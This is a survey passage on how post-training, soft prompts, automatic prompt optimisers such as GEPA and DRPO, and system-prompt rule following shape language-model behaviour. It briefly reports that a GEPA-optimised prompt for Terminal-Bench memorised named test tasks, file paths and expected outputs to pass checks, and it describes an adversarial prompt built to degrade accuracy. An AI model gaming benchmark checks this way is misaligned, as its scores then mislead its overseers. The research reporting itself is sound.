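If post-training mostly selects a manner of answering, it should change how the model turns its internal representation of a text into an answer, but leave the representation itself much the same. In November 2026, Laubrock tested this in *Represented but misread* on six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI.

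He first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes distinguished the two kinds of text in every model. Their median sensitivity, on a scale where 0 is chance, was 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance, and sometimes below it. Post-training lowered the sensitivity of these answers by 0.34 on average, with a decline in 14 of 18 comparisons. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, but with those examples every post-trained model he compared still did worse than its base model.

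Post-training had the opposite effect on how well models judged negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, probes could detect almost perfectly whether such a statement was true, yet several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected this. The same kind of training therefore improved one judgement and damaged another, though the relevant information was available inside the model in both cases.

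Laubrock calls the results "largely consistent" with the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of how the models represent the text. But the change extended beyond the last layers, where the word "superficial" might place it. When he combined layers from before and after training in two of the models, the early layers carried the change in authorship judgements and the middle layers carried the repair of negated statements.

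He also fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news articles. Adding the judgements improved its answers on newspaper and textbook texts, but on chat messages it made the model rank human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. The features that distinguish AI text evidently differ between newspapers and chats. The authorship results also depend on how the question is worded, since only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three wordings. Other researchers can't check the results because the texts are private.

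### Wrong sums that teach the right layout

Misra, Vinod and Dai (November 2026) separate form from reasoning more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model on a few three-line examples with correct layout but nonsensical arithmetic, such as 655 plus 115 making 26. They then trained the model on the GSM8K training problems, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

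| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Problems solved in at least one of two attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.00% |
| Correct solutions to GSM8K problems | 60.71% |
| Eight wrong sums in the right layout | 69.30% |

Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model any mathematics, so they must have helped by teaching it a layout. Its reasoning improved during reinforcement learning, which used thousands of real problems. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on model solutions does worse because it restricts what the model tries afterwards. The exact ranking deserves some caution, though, because eight correct sums led to only 60.93%, and it is hard to see why wrong sums would teach a layout better than correct ones.

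The scoring also accounts for part of the gap. The grading program accepted answers only in an exact format, so a model that had never seen the format could lose marks even when its reasoning was correct. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, the model without prior fine-tuning solved 80.1% of the problems, less than ten percentage points behind the others, so it could produce a correct, properly formatted answer to most problems, but not reliably.

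These results come from one small model and one set of problems, but they are consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a model needs very few examples to learn form and many more to learn reasoning. Eight three-line sums would easily fit in a prompt, but Misra and colleagues didn't test whether putting them there during reinforcement learning would work as well as fine-tuning on them.

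## Prompts optimised by machine for one task

People wrote most of the prompts discussed so far by hand, and Zhao and colleagues' greedy search for examples suggests that a first attempt can be improved. A program can try hundreds of prompts for one task, or directly adjust the numbers that represent a prompt, and keep whatever scores best. Such prompts are the best evidence of how much prompting can achieve while the model's weights stay fixed, but a prompt fitted to one task may be useless for another.

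### Vectors in place of words

Before a language model processes a text, it replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. A written prompt can only use vectors from that table, while a soft prompt can use any vectors, including ones that don't correspond to any word.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts for Google's T5 models. They placed a set of vectors P before the vectors X for the input and minimised

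−log p_θ(y | [P; X])

over labelled examples, where y is the right answer. Training adjusts the numbers in P and leaves the weights θ alone. One copy of the model can then serve many tasks, with a different P in front of each request.

The largest T5 model has 11 billion parameters. A soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480, fewer than one for every 500,000 in the model. The main experiments used 100 vectors, or about 410,000 parameters. Each vector can hold much more information than a word. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, while specifying a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 65,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

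Lester and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Fine-tuning did clearly better with small models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, the soft prompts matched even a model fine-tuned on all eight tasks together, and a prompt of just one vector was enough for a strong result. Soft prompts also did far better than written ones. A T5 model with a soft prompt beat GPT-3, a model more than 220 times larger, when GPT-3 was prompted with worked examples.

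How well soft prompts worked depended on the kind of pre-training. T5 was pre-trained to fill gaps in text, and every answer began with a special marker. Fine-tuning easily overrides this pattern, but soft prompts often didn't, and on many tasks the mid-sized models never produced a valid label and scored 0%. Soft prompts worked reliably at every size only after the researchers continued pre-training on ordinary text for a tenth as many steps as the original run.

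### Moving a soft prompt

A soft prompt trained on one dataset can also work on others for the same kind of task. Lester and colleagues trained prompts on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on questions about other texts. On school textbooks, the soft prompt scored 66.8 and the fine-tuned model 54.3. On biomedical articles, the soft prompt scored 79.1 and the fine-tuned model 77.9, but on DROP, which also uses Wikipedia, fine-tuning was ahead by 1.8 points. The researchers suggest that a model can memorise quirks of its training data when all its weights are trained, and that training only a small prompt makes this less likely.

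When the researchers looked for the words closest to their learned vectors, they often found the task's own labels, and they suspect that the prompt stores the permitted answers. A prompt that makes "True" and "False" more likely would presumably harm performance on a different kind of task, such as translation. Wang, Si and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they used a soft prompt to absorb a task's format and then removed the prompt for other tasks.

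Moving a soft prompt to another model is harder still. If the other model uses vectors of a different length, it can't take the prompt as input. Even if the lengths match, training fitted the numbers to one model's weights, and there is no reason to expect them to work the same way with another's. Finding the words nearest to the vectors is little help in translating them. Some vectors had neighbours such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts as a whole made no sense to people.

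### What a prefix cannot change

Part of the limit on prompts comes from attention, the operation by which a model gathers information from other tokens. For the position it is working on, an attention layer gives each token j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_l exp(s_l).

Its output is o = Σ a_j v_j, where v_j is the information that token j supplies. Now place one extra vector before the text, with score s₀ and information v₀. It takes a share a₀ of the attention, and every other token's weight shrinks by the same factor, 1 − a₀. The new output is

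o′ = a₀ v₀ + (1 − a₀) o.

The attention ratio between any two of the original tokens is still exp(s_j − s_l), which doesn't contain the prefix. Petrov and colleagues (2023) stated the general result in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a prefix can't change the relative attention among the content tokens and only adds a bias to the layer's output. Fine-tuning can change the ratio because it can change the weights that produce the scores.

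A made-up example with one layer shows why this matters. Suppose the layer reads two tokens from a landlord's letter. The first supplies +1 if the letter is friendly and −1 if it is cold, and the second supplies +1 if the rent goes up and −1 if it goes down. Pre-training has left the layer with twice as much attention on tone as on rent. The task is to tell from the output whether the rent goes up. The prefix in the table takes half the attention and supplies +1.

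| Letter | Original output | With the prefix | With the two attention weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, rent up | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Friendly, rent down | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Cold, rent up | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cold, rent down | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

In the original output, a friendly letter about a lower rent scores above a cold letter about a higher one, so no cut-off separates rent increases from rent decreases. The prefix, like any other, shifts the outputs and brings them closer together but keeps their order. Fine-tuning could swap the weights, which would make the output positive exactly when the rent goes up.

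The restriction is much looser in real models because they have dozens of layers. Whatever the prefix adds in the first layer becomes part of the input to the second, where it can change the scores of different tokens by different amounts. Li and Liang's *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) trains separate vectors for every layer. It ranks this method as the most expressive, followed by vectors at the input alone and then written prompts. Its input-only version did significantly worse than the full one, though Lester and colleagues later found that vectors at the input were sufficient for large T5 models.

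Other theorists claim that prompts can do much more. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) cites *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* and another paper on the Turing completeness of prompting. A universal approximator can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, and a Turing-complete system can carry out any computation. These claims are compatible with the one-layer result because they concern what is possible with suitable weights, which somebody could choose so that the model treats its prompt as a program. A model trained to predict web pages may not have such weights, and a proof that a suitable prompt exists doesn't help anyone find it.

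Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, derive a limit on prompting that does not depend on the model's layers. They treat a pre-trained model as a Bayesian predictor, which starts with probabilities learned from its training data and updates them based on the text so far. A prompt is then evidence, and for some tasks no prompt can produce the right predictions, so the weights have to change.

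Coin flips illustrate how this can happen. Suppose a model has learned from coins of every possible bias, all equally common. After h heads and t tails, it gives the next head a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + h + t). The new task uses only two kinds of coin, equally common, which land heads 80% or 20% of the time. The correct probability of another head is 68% after one head and almost 80% after a long run of heads. With two heads and two tails as a prompt, the model gives 57% after one head, which is too low, 81% after ten, which is about right, and 95% after fifty, which is too high. A longer prompt makes the model learn too slowly, and a shorter one makes it overshoot sooner. Training on the two kinds of coin would easily fix this. The argument only covers prompts made of actual flips, since a learned vector isn't evidence about anything.

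### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

A program can also search for better wording. In *GEPA* (short for "Genetic-Pareto"), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to read records of failed attempts and revise the instructions. The method needs a task with a score, a set of training problems and a simple starting prompt. It works in rollouts, each of which is one scored attempt at one problem.

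1. The program sets aside some of the training problems for selection and scores the starting prompt on them.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a handful of the other problems, recording the model's reasoning, its output and any comments from the scoring program, such as an error message.
3. A language model receives the prompt with these records, works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
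4. The program runs the new version on the same handful of problems. If the score hasn't improved, it discards the version.
5. If the score has improved, the program tests the new version on all the selection problems and adds it to the pool.
6. When the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection problems.

In one of the systems tested, the model searches twice to answer a question that requires facts from several documents. The starting prompt for the second search named only the inputs and the output. GEPA's version instructs the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

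In step 2, GEPA finds which prompts have the top score on each selection problem and drops any prompt that another one dominates. It then picks one of the rest, with probability proportional to the number of problems on which it has the top score. A prompt with a mediocre average therefore stays in the pool if it solves a problem that no other prompt solves. Always revising the best prompt so far tends to get stuck on one idea. Across four tasks, it gave an average gain of 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

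### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a problem and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. They expected GEPA to need fewer attempts because it can use the text of each attempt as well as the score, while GRPO learns only from the scores. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, and GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task.

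| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, checking claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, getting outside help without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench, following unfamiliar checkable constraints | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
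| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO corresponds to IFBench, where GEPA had found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over whole searches, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO, which is still a large reduction, particularly since it used most of them to compare prompts rather than improve them.

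GEPA's big gains were on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the starting prompts left out much of what the model needed to know about its role in the system. On competition mathematics, where better instructions are less of a substitute for better reasoning, GRPO beat GEPA by six points. The result also depends on how good the GRPO runs were, and a gain of one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 rollouts is a weak baseline. These runs trained only a small addition to the weights, but Agrawal and colleagues report a similar outcome when they trained all the weights.

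IFBench, which uses Pyatkin and colleagues' 58 new types of constraint, is the closest of the six to general instruction following. GEPA gained less than two points on it with Qwen3 8B and about five with GPT-4.1 Mini. A variant of GEPA that merges parts of different prompts scored 28.2 with Qwen3 8B, well below the starting prompt. Perhaps a prompt can add little when each request already states its constraints and the difficulty is in meeting them.

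Qwen3 8B had already undergone extensive fine-tuning, and Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's success partly to recent models following instructions better. The experiment therefore compares two ways of adapting a fine-tuned model to a task. It doesn't show that a long list of instructions would help a base model as much.

### What later tests found

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026). On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. Human-written prompts raised the scores by two and four points, respectively. On HotpotQA, GEPA helped neither model. DeepSeek's score fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and for Qwen the search ended with the prompt it had started from.

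This is consistent with the 20-point gain in the original paper. Giummarra and colleagues gave their models all the relevant paragraphs along with some irrelevant ones, so there was no search strategy to explain, and a one-line prompt already scored above 80. Even the hand-written prompt lowered scores there. Part of the gain in mathematics also came from the format of the answers. DeepSeek's new prompt included instructions to give exact values instead of decimals and to write multiple-choice answers the way the scoring program expected, which turned near misses into correct answers. With the better prompt, Qwen solved 22 problems it had missed with the original and missed 3 it had solved. Its token use per problem also rose by 63%, mostly because the new prompt was much longer.

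Giummarra and colleagues also estimate how much of an apparent gain comes from luck in selection. If a search tests k prompts that are really no better than the original on n problems, the best of them will still appear better by roughly

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the spread of the differences between problems. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with 9 prompts and 100 problems, this comes to 3.8 points. The winner's lead during selection was only 1.3 points, and it vanished on new problems. In mathematics the lead was 6.0 points against an expected 3.4, and it held up. The formula treats the prompts as independent, which revisions of one another are not, so it is only a rough guide.

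Researchers with rival methods report further weaknesses, but their baselines call for some caution because they have an interest in the outcome. According to *MAGE* (2026), GEPA overfitted when it had 30 training examples, and a fixed prompt for mathematical reasoning, which required no search, did better than every optimiser of this type. In *PrefPO* (2026), GEPA averaged 87.0% on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 87.3% for MIPROv2, an older optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues had beaten easily. But in *ESPO* (2026), when both started from a deliberately bad prompt, GEPA scored 70.9% and MIPROv2 scored 44.0%.

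A search that raises one score may neglect the developer's other requirements. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, using GEPA and two other optimisers on Claude Haiku 4.5. For HotpotQA, the starting prompt required a single JSON object (a standard data format) and nothing else. It also required sources, an answer of at most 20 words, and the word "UNANSWERABLE" where the context didn't settle the question. The optimisers' score measured only whether answers were correct.

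GEPA raised the share of correct answers from 19.3% to 53.6%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model properly declined to answer fell from 89.3% to 32.7%. The requirements were nearly always still in the prompt, but the new prompts led the model to reason at length before the JSON object. Responses were limited to 200 tokens, so many broke off before reaching an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model declined 87.8% of unanswerable questions, and correct answers rose to 62.2%. The optimisers had so done little damage to the content of the answers, but the model now often ignored the instruction to output only JSON, a problem that the score alone would not show.

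None of the three optimisers helped on IFEval. Average changes ranged from −0.9 to +0.1 points, though the starting prompt already scored 90.8, which left limited room for improvement. IFBench left far more room, but the gains reported above for Qwen3 8B were nearly as small. *FAPO* (2026), another rival, also treated prompt changes as insufficient on IFBench and altered the steps of the system instead.

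GEPA was no more successful on a task involving values. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to use it to make Qwen3-8B endorse people's actions only where a human respondent had. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had found no instruction better than the original. GEPA depends on informative failures, and a single label for each response may give the reflecting model too little information.

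Neither Giummarra and colleagues nor Han and Kim trained a model with reinforcement learning, so they didn't test GEPA's advantage over GRPO. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) gives one reason to expect a limit to GEPA's gains. GEPA made Qwen3-8B considerably better at tic-tac-toe but left it well short of a reference player. The model also became much more repetitive with GEPA's prompt, and the number of different move sequences it played in 200 games against one opponent fell from 96 to 6.

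### Wording travels better between models than between tasks

Unlike a soft prompt, a written one can be given to any model. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over the six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. On HoVer, the Qwen3 8B prompt scored higher than the one written for GPT-4.1 Mini. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports moving a prompt from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite, where neither people nor programs could clearly improve on it. GEPA's prompts largely describe the task, and another model can use that description too.

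For the same reason, it is unlikely to help with other tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) gives an extreme example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 195. It included some general advice on working methods, but also lessons for individual test tasks, listed by name, with exact file paths, error messages and the output needed to pass the checks. These lessons would lengthen the prompt without helping a model summarise a tenant's letter.

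Extra text in a prompt can also greatly reduce accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because the model usually ended its responses by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

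### DRPO: optimising a prompt for every request

The methods above improve a score on a defined task. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to making a model a good general assistant. Its method, DRPO, searches for a system prompt and example answers that make a base model behave like a tuned one.

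No single score suits every request. A poem should be creative, while a question about today's news should get an admission that the model can't look it up. For each request q, GPT-4 Turbo therefore selects between two and five criteria from a list of 14, or proposes new ones, and rates the response σ on each from 1 to 5. The reward is the average,

R(σ) = (1/|R_q|) Σ r(σ),

where R_q is the set of criteria chosen for the request and r(σ) the rating on one of them.

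The search has two stages. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo revises the answers to 16 example requests, half of them harmful and half ordinary, five times each in response to the ratings. The same improved examples are used for every model. The second stage searches for a system prompt for one particular model. It begins with a single sentence about being a helpful assistant, and in each of 20 rounds it tries the current prompts on a new request, has GPT-4 Turbo write revisions and keeps the best two. In use, the model receives the final system prompt along with the two examples most similar to the user's request, so part of DRPO's prompt depends on the request.

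Singla and colleagues tested DRPO on the 800 ordinary requests from URIAL's original test, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each score is the average of the test's five non-safety ratings.

| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, URIAL | Base, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
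| Llama-3-8B | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that base models with DRPO outperform their tuned counterparts. That is true of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B but not of Llama-3-8B, the newest of the three, where the tuned model is ahead by 0.19. URIAL had also fallen behind on newer models. (The URIAL score for Llama-3-8B may be a copying error, because all five of its ratings are identical to those for the tuned Mistral-7B.)

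The comparison also gives the base model an optimised prompt and the tuned model a basic one. When both use DRPO, the tuned model scores level with the base model for Mistral-7B and higher for the other two (by half a point for Llama-3-8B). Fine-tuning therefore still helps two of the three models when the prompt is optimised, and optimising the prompt also helps tuned models. In Zhao and colleagues' result, by contrast, URIAL's fixed prompt made a tuned model worse.

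The test probably favours DRPO, because one version of a model steered the search, another version judged the results, and all five qualities in the score were among the search's criteria. The largest gains over URIAL were in depth, which may partly reflect the judge's bias towards long answers. Singla and colleagues left out the safety ratings because every method scored close to the maximum, so the test can't show whether DRPO would withstand a determined attacker. DRPO also depends indirectly on human supervision, though they call it free of such supervision, because its standard for a good answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences.

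Singla and colleagues found that a prompt works best on the model for which the search wrote it. The prompts do contain advice fitted to each model. Mistral-7B's warns against needless repetition, a common fault in small models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's warns against jargon. However, the differences are tiny:

| Base model | Prompt written for Mistral-7B | Prompt written for Llama-2-70B | Basic prompt |
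|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.06 | 4.03 | 4.04 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.19 | 4.23 | 4.17 |

All of these include the optimised examples, and with them even the basic prompt scores within 0.06 points of the best. When the researchers removed the examples but kept Llama-2-70B's optimised system prompt, the model's score fell to 3.63. Most of DRPO's benefit for a base model therefore comes from the example answers, which work about equally well for different models. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that URIAL's examples mattered but its rules did not.

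## System prompts as standing rules for fine-tuned models

DRPO's search for better prompts helped both base and tuned models. Developers now mostly write prompts for tuned models, usually as system prompts. A tuned model already acts like an assistant without a prompt, but the developer needs to know whether it will follow the prompt's rules when the tasks vary, the conversation runs long or a user asks for something the rules forbid.

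### Why developers write rules instead of training

Suppose a landlord sets up an assistant for repairs. In the system prompt, he tells the model to log repair requests, ask which flat the tenant lives in and decline anything unrelated. He can write this in an hour, and if tenants keep leaving out their phone numbers, he can add a rule the same day. Training the rules into the weights would require a separate version of the model for one building, and a new version whenever a rule changed.

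Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed claims about system prompts in 287 papers from 2022 to 2025. The papers often say that people without technical training can read and edit a prompt, and that one model can serve many businesses, each with its own rules. One paper calls changing a model in this way "almost seamless". Another argues that detailed prompts customise a model faster and more cheaply than fine-tuning and still give strong results on specialised tasks. However, long prompts slow down responses and make each one more expensive.

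### Requests that conflict with the rules

A language model reads the developer's rules and the user's message as one sequence of tokens. Unlike an operating system, it has no code that checks who gave a command before obeying it. As Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out, it has to learn from training that the rules come first. It can therefore break them even when nobody is trying to trick it.

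Mu and colleagues collected real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own assistants, and from HuggingChat, a free service. They counted the guardrails in each prompt, meaning rules that a response clearly follows or breaks, and found an average of 5.1. "Respond only in English" is a guardrail, but an instruction to be humorous is not.

The team edited 14 of these prompts for clarity, added a rule to stay on task, and built three tests:

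- **Handwritten cases.** There are 239 requests, some compatible with the rules and others in conflict with them. About half of the cases also add a list of banned words to the system prompt.
- **Distractors.** In 504 further cases, the conversation contains 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation.
- **IFEval constraints as standing rules.** Each IFEval prompt is split, so that the constraints stand in the system prompt and the task in the user's message.

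In one handwritten case, the system prompt describes an assistant that writes sales emails and doesn't engage with other topics. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for a cold email to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the email. GPT-4o replied that it only helped with sales emails, which counts as the right answer. GPT-4o also judged the first two tests, and it agreed with the researchers on 94% of 134 responses.

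These tests measure obedience to the developer, which isn't the same as helpfulness. If the tenant pastes her rent letter into the landlord's repair assistant and asks for a summary, the rules require the model to refuse. A high score means developers can rely on the model to follow their rules, whether or not those rules are good for users.

### Training a model to obey its prompt

Mu and colleagues then built training data from another 1,850 system prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules in each prompt and wrote about ten user messages for it, half of which conflicted with a rule. In one prompt, the model plays Carlos, a duck who may answer only in quacks and descriptions of what he does, and one of the conflicting messages asks for his opinion on geopolitics. GPT-4o wrote the answers. Data from other sources, such as real conversations and refusals, brought the total to about 151,000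 examples. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the same number of examples with generic system prompts that say little more than "You are an AI assistant".

They followed this with direct preference optimisation on about 30,000 pairs of responses. For a system prompt c, a request x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, this minimises

−log σ(β [log (p_θ(y₁ | c, x) / p₀(y₁ | c, x)) − log (p_θ(y₂ | c, x) / p₀(y₂ | c, x))]),

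where p₀ is the model before this stage and β controls how far it may move. The loss falls as y₁ becomes more probable relative to y₂. In a third of the pairs, y₂ is a response to the same request written for a different system prompt. It may be a perfectly good answer in itself, so the model can learn to reject it only by paying attention to c.

| Model | Handwritten cases passed | Distractor cases passed | IFEval constraints in the system prompt |
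|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base model, tuned with generic system prompts | 38.9% | 21.2% | 52.1% |
| The same base model, tuned on the realistic mixture | 46.0% | 24.6% | 59.4% |
| The same, with preference training as well | 64.9% | 66.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as Meta tuned it | 47.3% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Meta's model, tuned further on the realistic mixture | 50.6% | 29.2% | 64.3% |
| Meta's model with preference training only | 72.0% | 83.3% | 77.0% |
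| Meta's model with both | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% | 78.1% |
| o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model | 83.3% | 81.5% | 93.8% |

Every model in the table was given the same system prompts, so the differences between rows come from the models. For Llama-3-8B, a different training set and a round of preference training raised the share of handwritten cases passed from 39% to 65%. As with Bing Chat, much of the system prompt's apparent effect comes from fine-tuning. The training also carried over to unseen prompts. But the 14 test prompts come from the same two websites as the training prompts, so this is an easier test than holding out an entire type of task, as the FLAN team did.

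When Mu and colleagues tuned Meta's model on the realistic mixture, which contained only good examples, its score on distractors fell from 61.9% to 29.2%, and two other tuned Llama models also got worse. Most of the examples were single exchanges, which may be why models trained on them lost track of their rules in longer conversations. Preference training more than reversed the loss. It also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on distractors well above GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had written many of the preferred responses, but copying it is unlikely to explain a score so much higher than its own. Mu and colleagues suggest that examples of failure are especially useful here because such rules have clear right and wrong answers.

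Meta's model also improved without training when the researchers changed how it chose its tokens. They ran it both with and without the system prompt and scored each possible next token w as

s(w) = log p(w | x) + γ [log p(w | c, x) − log p(w | x)].

At γ = 1, this is the usual log probability with the system prompt. A larger γ amplifies the difference the system prompt makes. Increasing γ raised the score on handwritten cases from 47.3% to 57.7% and on distractors from 61.9% to 78.8%, though these figures use the best setting for each test. The model evidently had some tendency to follow the rules, but it was too weak under ordinary sampling. After both kinds of training, increasing γ added at most three points on any of the three tests.

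The distractors work by in-context learning. URIAL used in-context learning to steer base models, but here it pulls a tuned model away from its instructions. For a trained 8-billion-parameter model, adding more examples made the task harder when they appeared as separate turns, but not when they were all in one message.

Reasoning before answering seems to help models find the relevant rule in a long context, and o3-mini did best on the handwritten cases. But reasoning isn't enough on its own, since DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 passed only 46.9% of those cases. R1's chat template puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without a marker to identify it. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepSeek did not prioritize following system prompts.

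### More rules, and rules that clash

The same team also tested how adding more rules affects compliance. They took the system prompt of an adventure game from the GPT Store and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring certain text under a certain condition. The test messages triggered the conditions but never conflicted with the rules. Five models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, did reasonably well with a few rules. As the number of rules grew, all five models' pass rates approached zero, though o3-mini did better than the rest.

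Some of this decline comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model follows rule i with probability pᵢ and its failures are independent, it follows all n rules with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. At 95% per rule, that is 77% for five rules and 36% for twenty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a single constraint, included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time, and produced the right number of bullet points 88% of the time, paragraphs 87% of the time and sentences 73% of the time. If a system prompt set all five constraints and failures were independent, 52% of responses would satisfy all of them. The model would therefore look much less reliable to a developer who measures how many responses are fully correct than to one who measures how often each rule is followed.

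Rules can also conflict. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested up to ten instructions at once and found that tension between them explains an important part of the decline in instruction following as more are added. For example, a model can hardly follow both a rule requiring two sentences and one requiring three paragraphs. Correcting the model's responses raised the share of instructions followed by up to 7 points with two instructions, but only up to 4 points with ten, when developers need the correction more.

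In a 2025 study summarised in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Jaroslawicz and colleagues went much further, giving 20 models from seven providers between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a threshold number of rules and then declined more sharply. Independent errors can't produce that pattern, because they would leave the share of rules followed unchanged and make the share of fully correct responses fall from the start. Past the threshold, each additional rule seems to make the others harder to follow. Keyword rules are unusually easy to state and check, so the thresholds are weak evidence of how many rules a model can manage when each calls for judgement.

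### One simple directive

A tuned model can fail even when it has only one rule to follow. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave 20 instruction-tuned open models the multiple-choice questions from MMLU and told them to reply with only the label of the correct option. The researchers changed only the labels between tests. Average accuracy was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

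The questions stayed the same, so knowledge can't explain these gaps. Microsoft's Phi-3 models scored about 64% with number labels and almost exactly zero with letter labels. Lim and Lim accepted only an exact match with the label, so a model got no credit if it named the right option but added anything else. This probably accounts for a good part of the difference. But the instruction asked for only the label, and a program that requires a single letter couldn't use those answers either.

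Another test removed the text of the options and left only the labels. A model that simply picked a label would be right 25% of the time. Average accuracy was 23.3% with numbers but only about 13% with letters or Roman numerals, so the models often didn't give the right kind of answer. This version tests obedience less clearly, because a model could sensibly reply that the options are blank. On the original questions, adding three worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference, though they would have shown a base model the format.

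The models had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers stored the weights at reduced precision to fit most models on one graphics card. The results therefore don't transfer to the largest commercial systems. The 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and OLMo-2 did well, varying by little more than one point across the three kinds of label. But larger models did not always do better, since one Llama model with 70 billion parameters fell from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model improved with every kind of label from its first version to its third, probably because of better training, since its size stayed the same.

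### Rules over many turns

MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, whereas people may talk to an assistant for an hour. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) introduced EvolIF, a test in which each conversation continues until the model fails three times in a row, which represents the simulated user running out of patience. A program tracks up to twelve kinds of constraint, such as length, format, forbidden words or tone. At each turn it may add, change or drop a constraint, start a new topic or return to an old one, and a language model turns the result into a natural message.

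| Model | Average turns before the end | Turns with every constraint met | Longest run without a failure | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 44.4% |
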